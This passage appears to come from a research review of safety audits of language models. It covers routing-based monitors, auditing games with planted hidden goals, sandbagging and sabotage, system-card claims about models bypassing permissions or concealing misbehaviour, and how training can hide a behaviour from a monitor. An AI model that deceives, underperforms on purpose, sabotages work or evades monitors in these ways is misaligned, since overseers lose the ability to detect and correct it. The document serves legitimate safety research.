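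Without the monitor, the model answered unsafe requests or refused safe ones in 33.6% of tests. With it, the error rate fell to 4.4%. A similar classifier that used the last layer's ordinary activations had an error rate of 5.3%. Most of the difference comes from refusals of safe requests (5.5% with the router monitor and 9.5% with the other classifier), which depend on where each classifier's threshold is set. The router monitor also used data from every layer, while the other classifier used only one, so the result doesn't establish that routing is a better signal.

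Router scores at a given layer can't contain more information than the vector the router receives, because each score is a weighted sum of that vector's numbers. When Wang and colleagues predicted reasoning activities for single tokens, the best single layer of router scores gave, as expected, a lower F1 (0.61) than the best layer of ordinary activations (0.66). Combining scores from nine layers closed the gap, using 1,152 numbers instead of 2,048. Both kinds of probe need very little computation, so the practical advantage of router scores is that they take up a sixteenth of the space of the full vectors. An auditor who thinks of a new question months later can train a new probe on the saved scores.

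The Qwen3-VL monitor was much less reliable on kinds of risk missing from its training data. When Yang and colleagues left requests that combined an unsafe image with harmless text out of that data, the share of these requests that got past the safeguards rose from 14.5% to 83.4%, nearly the same as the 84.5% that got past with no monitor. The monitor caught every unsafe request in two other benchmarks, but one that flagged everything would have done equally well, because those tests measured only missed unsafe requests.

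A monitor for unusual inputs would ideally need no examples of what to look for. One candidate signal is the router's entropy, which is high when the router spreads its probabilities over many experts, which may indicate uncertainty about where to send a token. *Variational Routing* (2026) tested whether such signals could distinguish familiar science questions from questions about medicine and law. It reports better detection when the router is modified to also estimate its own uncertainty, but an auditor can't get that estimate from ordinary router records.

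Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, give another reason not to rely on router entropy alone. They tested how well it detected answers containing false statements in two models. Its AUC was 0.57 in OLMoE and 0.33 in Gemma 4, where guessing gives 0.5, so high entropy was weakly associated with false answers in OLMoE and with true ones in Gemma 4. A classifier that combined several routing signals with non-routing signals reached 0.88 and 0.91, compared with 0.85 and 0.90 for HaluNet, which uses only non-routing signals.

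Collecting all the signals for the combined classifier also made generation take about 2.5 times as long. Some of those signals require comparing the outputs of the chosen experts. HaluNet needed much less computation.

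## Safety audits that used sparse features or circuits

A router record, a readable neuron or a small circuit can each be useful to an auditor, but none of them establishes that a model is safe. An audit of a model's internals has to do four things:

- Find problems that nobody has named in advance. If auditors already suspect a problem, they can usually test for it directly.
- Show that an internal feature causes the behaviour and doesn't just accompany it.
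- State how much of the model it covered, because a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it was thorough.
- Predict what the model will do on inputs the auditors haven't tried.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that behavioural tests are not reliable enough for auditors to skip a model's internals, because safety training and adversarial testing are not robust against deceptive models. Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't fully solve this. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found many behaviours in reasoning models whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. In some cases, the reasoning did not reflect the real cause.

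To measure how well an audit works, researchers need a model with a known fault, so they train a fault into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. This is called an auditing game.

### A hidden goal

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden goal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as one in which sparse autoencoders helped reveal an unwanted trait. But four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

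AI agents can repeat an audit because each run starts without knowledge of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it found the model's hidden goal in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early guess, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

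Anthropic concluded that the interpretability tools and the search of training data were key to winning. This is the most favourable result for internal evidence in these games. However, the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be unrepresentative. An outside auditor may also lack access to the training data.

In another test, a different agent that only held conversations found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. This measures coverage directly but imprecisely, because with only ten behaviours the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

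### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model. Each of their 56 models has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that display it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

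The auditor was an agent based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most versions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each success rate in this table averages 896 runs, 16 on each model.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
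| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied settings in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied answer openings for the model to complete | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools each use a second language model to write up to 100 different inputs and collect the results for the auditor, without reading activations. When the auditor had to write such inputs itself, it succeeded no more often than with chat alone.

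Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and the same was true of the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into likely next words. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case where the autoencoder helped, though they chose it to illustrate a tool making a difference, so it isn't typical. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a list of active features, some of them about AI governance and criticism of government. Two of the tools that don't read activations each reached 15 of 16.

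In another case, the features were relevant, but the agent didn't follow up on them. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheating.

The agent saw the dictionary's features from 50 fixed prompts and couldn't request others, so it might never have seen a feature that is active only in unusual situations. The dictionary also came from the original Llama model, so it may have had no entry for something that the later training created. The tool did little for this agent, but a more skilled auditor who could choose the prompts might get more from it.

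The researchers also found a fault that nobody had planted, the kind of unnamed problem an audit should find, and reading transcripts was enough to find it. They had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behaviour, which showed that some models continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. The researchers traced this to an error in the training data for the stronger method, corrected the data and repeated the experiments. In a targeted test of the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

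### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether evidence from inside a model helps to investigate behaviour that nobody deliberately planted. They had an AI investigator look for odd responses to ordinary prompts, edit each prompt in several ways, and measure how often the behaviour occurred with the edited prompts.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function that takes two parameters, "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so with 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma misstated the range, for example as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

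The researchers then gave a second AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. They excluded edits that fell in between. In the Gemma example, the frequency moved by 83 points.

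Some of these agents could also read the model's activations. The agent with a sparse autoencoder could make five requests, each returning the 15 most active features for each of up to 32 tokens, for a total of up to 2,400 feature descriptions. Two other tools described activations in ordinary sentences. Agents did no better with any of the three tools than by reading the conversation alone, for either model studied. The result was the same when the researchers used agents from three companies, and when another model optimised each tool's prompts and settings overnight.

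The tools changed the agents' answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but very rarely the link between them. In cases where the edit did change the behaviour, the output of one tool that writes sentences stated a cause only 0.6% of the time. A list of active features can't show such a link, so the agent had to guess at causes from features that occurred together.

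The agents could only read activations, not change them, since an agent that could intervene might have run the experiment it was supposed to predict. So the negative result doesn't apply to ablation or other methods that test causes directly. But a dictionary used only for reading activations failed to provide two of the four things an audit needs: evidence of causes and predictions on new inputs.

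### Hidden ability and open sabotage

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran an auditing game about sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during tests. One team made five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes. They identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, compared with the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips.

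Linear probes picked up signs of deception in a sandbagging model that the auditors missed when they read its transcripts. But the probes also raised false alarms on harmless models with odd habits, and the auditors couldn't tell which readings to trust. The first team had deliberately trained those habits into the models, but real models may have odd habits too, so ordinary audits could produce similar false alarms.

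No one used a sparse autoencoder until the auditing game was over and the answers were known. Taylor and colleagues then found a feature, described as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, that was more active when one model was underperforming. The difference appeared only after they adjusted the activations to match the original model's on ordinary chat. Auditors might have found this feature and made the same adjustment without knowing the answers, but with thousands of features to choose from, they would also have found misleading ones. The researchers don't treat the result as evidence that the auditors could have won.

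A simpler method was to train a sandbagging model on one correct example of a test, which restored its full performance on that test. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability. A developer who only wants an accurate measure of ability may not need to know whether the model was sandbagging.

Auditors can do well from transcripts alone when a model doesn't try to hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher then had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly. However, he knew he was looking for sabotage, so the exercise didn't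 test whether he would have found a problem he hadn't been told to look for.

The agent's own summary identified only one of the three saboteurs, although it almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. Averaging the scores hid the evidence. For example, if 10 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for suspicious behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04, barely different from a harmless model's. Averages of feature activations could hide rare behaviour in the same way, so an auditor should also look at the highest values.

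### Internal features in system cards

Developers publish system cards to report on their testing of new models. Three of the researchers behind *Would this change your answer?* work at Anthropic. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues write that the company often uses in its system cards tools like the ones they tested, and discuss what their negative result means for this practice.

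The claims in the cards are usually about what a model believed. Recent examples are that a model regarded getting around its permissions as a legitimate strategy, and that a model knew its clean-up code was concealing misbehaviour. Such a reading can be valuable even if it doesn't predict anything, especially when a tool detects a concept like concealment that nobody had set it to look for. But the readings often come from a point after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive.

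Some of these claims also imply a prediction that an auditor could test. If a model got around its permissions because it thought this was legitimate, that is reassuring only if it wouldn't have done so otherwise. The auditor could check by running the task again with a prompt that clearly forbids the action. Karvonen and colleagues recommend such experiments where possible, but note that it is often hard to change one suspected cause without changing anything else. Until such tests succeed, they would treat causal claims from these tools as only "suggestive evidence".

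They also point out that most case studies in system cards don compare their findings with those of someone who read only the transcript. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the internal features revealed anything that wasn't already visible in the transcript. Adding it would take little work, since one person could write down their conclusions from the transcript before seeing the features.

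The behaviours in system cards, such as writing code to fool a grader, are usually more complex than those in the study. Karvonen and colleagues think complex behaviours may have clearer internal representations, which would make the tools more useful. But they add that failure on simple behaviours is not encouraging for behaviours that are harder to check.

### How realistic a planted fault is

Auditing game results also depend on how the researchers planted the faulty behaviour. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged over all tools, when the models had learned their behaviour from documents and had milder training against confessing. The agents succeeded in 22.2% of runs when the models had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Both groups of models had the same 14 behaviours.

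Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model, which can make a useful auditing tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to recommend buying a car, and found that the models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. They then trained new versions with the same rules by a gentler method, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones, and repeated the audits with nine interpretability tools. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. In a second collection of 19 models, its performance correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test.

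Planted faults can also make auditing tools look more effective than they are. Narrow training sometimes leaves traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text, and an auditor with access to the original model may be able to identify the planted behaviour by comparing the two. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace.

To get more realistic test models, Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the weights of the original and trained models:

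W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

If a weight is 1.0 in the original model and 1.4 in the trained model, q = 0.5 gives 1.2. A lower q preserves more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour, so the researcher must find a value that keeps enough of both.

### A safety case from a sparse model

The audits described so far applied dictionaries, probes or other tools to dense models. Gao and colleagues instead suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a subject such as deception, and using its circuits to support a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

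Using a sparse model's circuit to audit a dense model requires that the circuit describe the intact sparse model and that the sparse model describe the dense one. The pruning and bridge experiments so far haven't established either.

An auditor could test both links at once by comparing two experiments on the dense model. Suppose a circuit suggests that the model conceals failed software tests when the user mentions a deadline, which it does in 60% of such cases. The auditor first deletes the deadline from the prompt, and concealment falls to 5%. The auditor then restores the deadline but switches off its representation in the sparse model, and carries the change over the bridge. If concealment again falls to about 5%, the circuit explains most of the effect. If it falls only to 50%, the circuit accounts for 10 of the 55 percentage points, and most of the behaviour depends on something the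 sparse model doesn't capture. (These numbers are invented.)

Karvonen and colleagues ran tests like the first experiment for about $1 to $2 per investigation, each usually involving 5 to 15 edited prompts. At that rate, 300 investigations would cost about $300 to $600. Training the bridge would account for most of the cost of the second experiment.

Coverage is harder to establish, because the argument requires that the dense model has no other way to deceive. Auditors could plant many different deceptive behaviors in copies of the dense model and count how many the circuits reveal. If the circuits reveal all of 30 independent behaviors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 1%, they would have to reveal 299 without a miss. Each altered copy might also need its own bridge. Even then, the figure would apply only to behaviors like the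 planted ones, and the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues show how much the training method alone can affect the results.

Restricting the sparse model to deception saves computation but weakens the case that the audit has found every deceptive mechanism. A model probably deceives by using ordinary abilities, such as remembering what it has said and judging what the reader already knows. A sparse model trained only on obvious examples of deception could miss a method that uses those abilities in an unfamiliar way. In a more modest safety case, the auditor would claim only that one known mechanism exists and that a monitor can detect when it is active. The auditor would then have to measure how often the monitor misses that mechanism, but wouldn't have to show that there are no others.

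### Training against the audit

If developers know what auditors measure, they may train a model until it passes, which can remove the problem or only make it undetectable to the audit. Suppose a behaviour depends on the sum of two activations, initially (2, 0), and a monitor reads only the first. Training that penalises the monitor's reading could change the activations to (0, 0), which removes the behaviour, or to (0, 2), which leaves it intact. The monitor reads 0 in both cases, so the penalty is the same. If the behaviour also helps the model earn a reward elsewhere in training, (0, 2) gets the higher overall score.

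*AuditBench* provides some evidence of how such pressure affects internal tools. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the same tools did worse than chat alone by an average of 3.5 percentage points, even though the training had targeted only what the models wrote.

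This doesn't prove that the relevant information had moved or disappeared. Two of the five tools work by changing the model's answers, so training that makes confessions rarer would affect them directly. The agent also has to check its guesses in conversation, where these models reveal less. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could use labelled examples of the planted behaviour to fit new probes to the models from before and after that training. If the new probes work equally well on both, the information is still there.

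There is clearer evidence that training can leave a harmful mechanism in place. Liang and colleagues took OLMoE after ordinary safety training and forced it to use the experts it had used before that training. It became much less safe, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid those experts.

Training a model to be readable by limiting its active neurons or connections doesn't penalise any particular concept, so it doesn't specifically reward hiding deception. The model may still move whatever doesn't fit within the limit to where the limit doesn't apply. This seems to have happened in the SoLU models, which kept some features in weak activations. The Sparse Transformer rules this out in its feed-forward layers but doesn't restrict attention in the same way. Its circuit tests left attention running, so they wouldn't reveal whether more of the computation had moved there.

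Gao and colleagues limited the weights in both attention and feed-forward layers, which leaves fewer places to hide a computation. A developer can also keep some audit tools out of training. If the tools used in training show an improvement and the reserved ones don't, the model has probably learned to pass the audit without losing the behaviour. But the reserved tools lose their value if the developer repeatedly uses their scores to choose between versions of the model.
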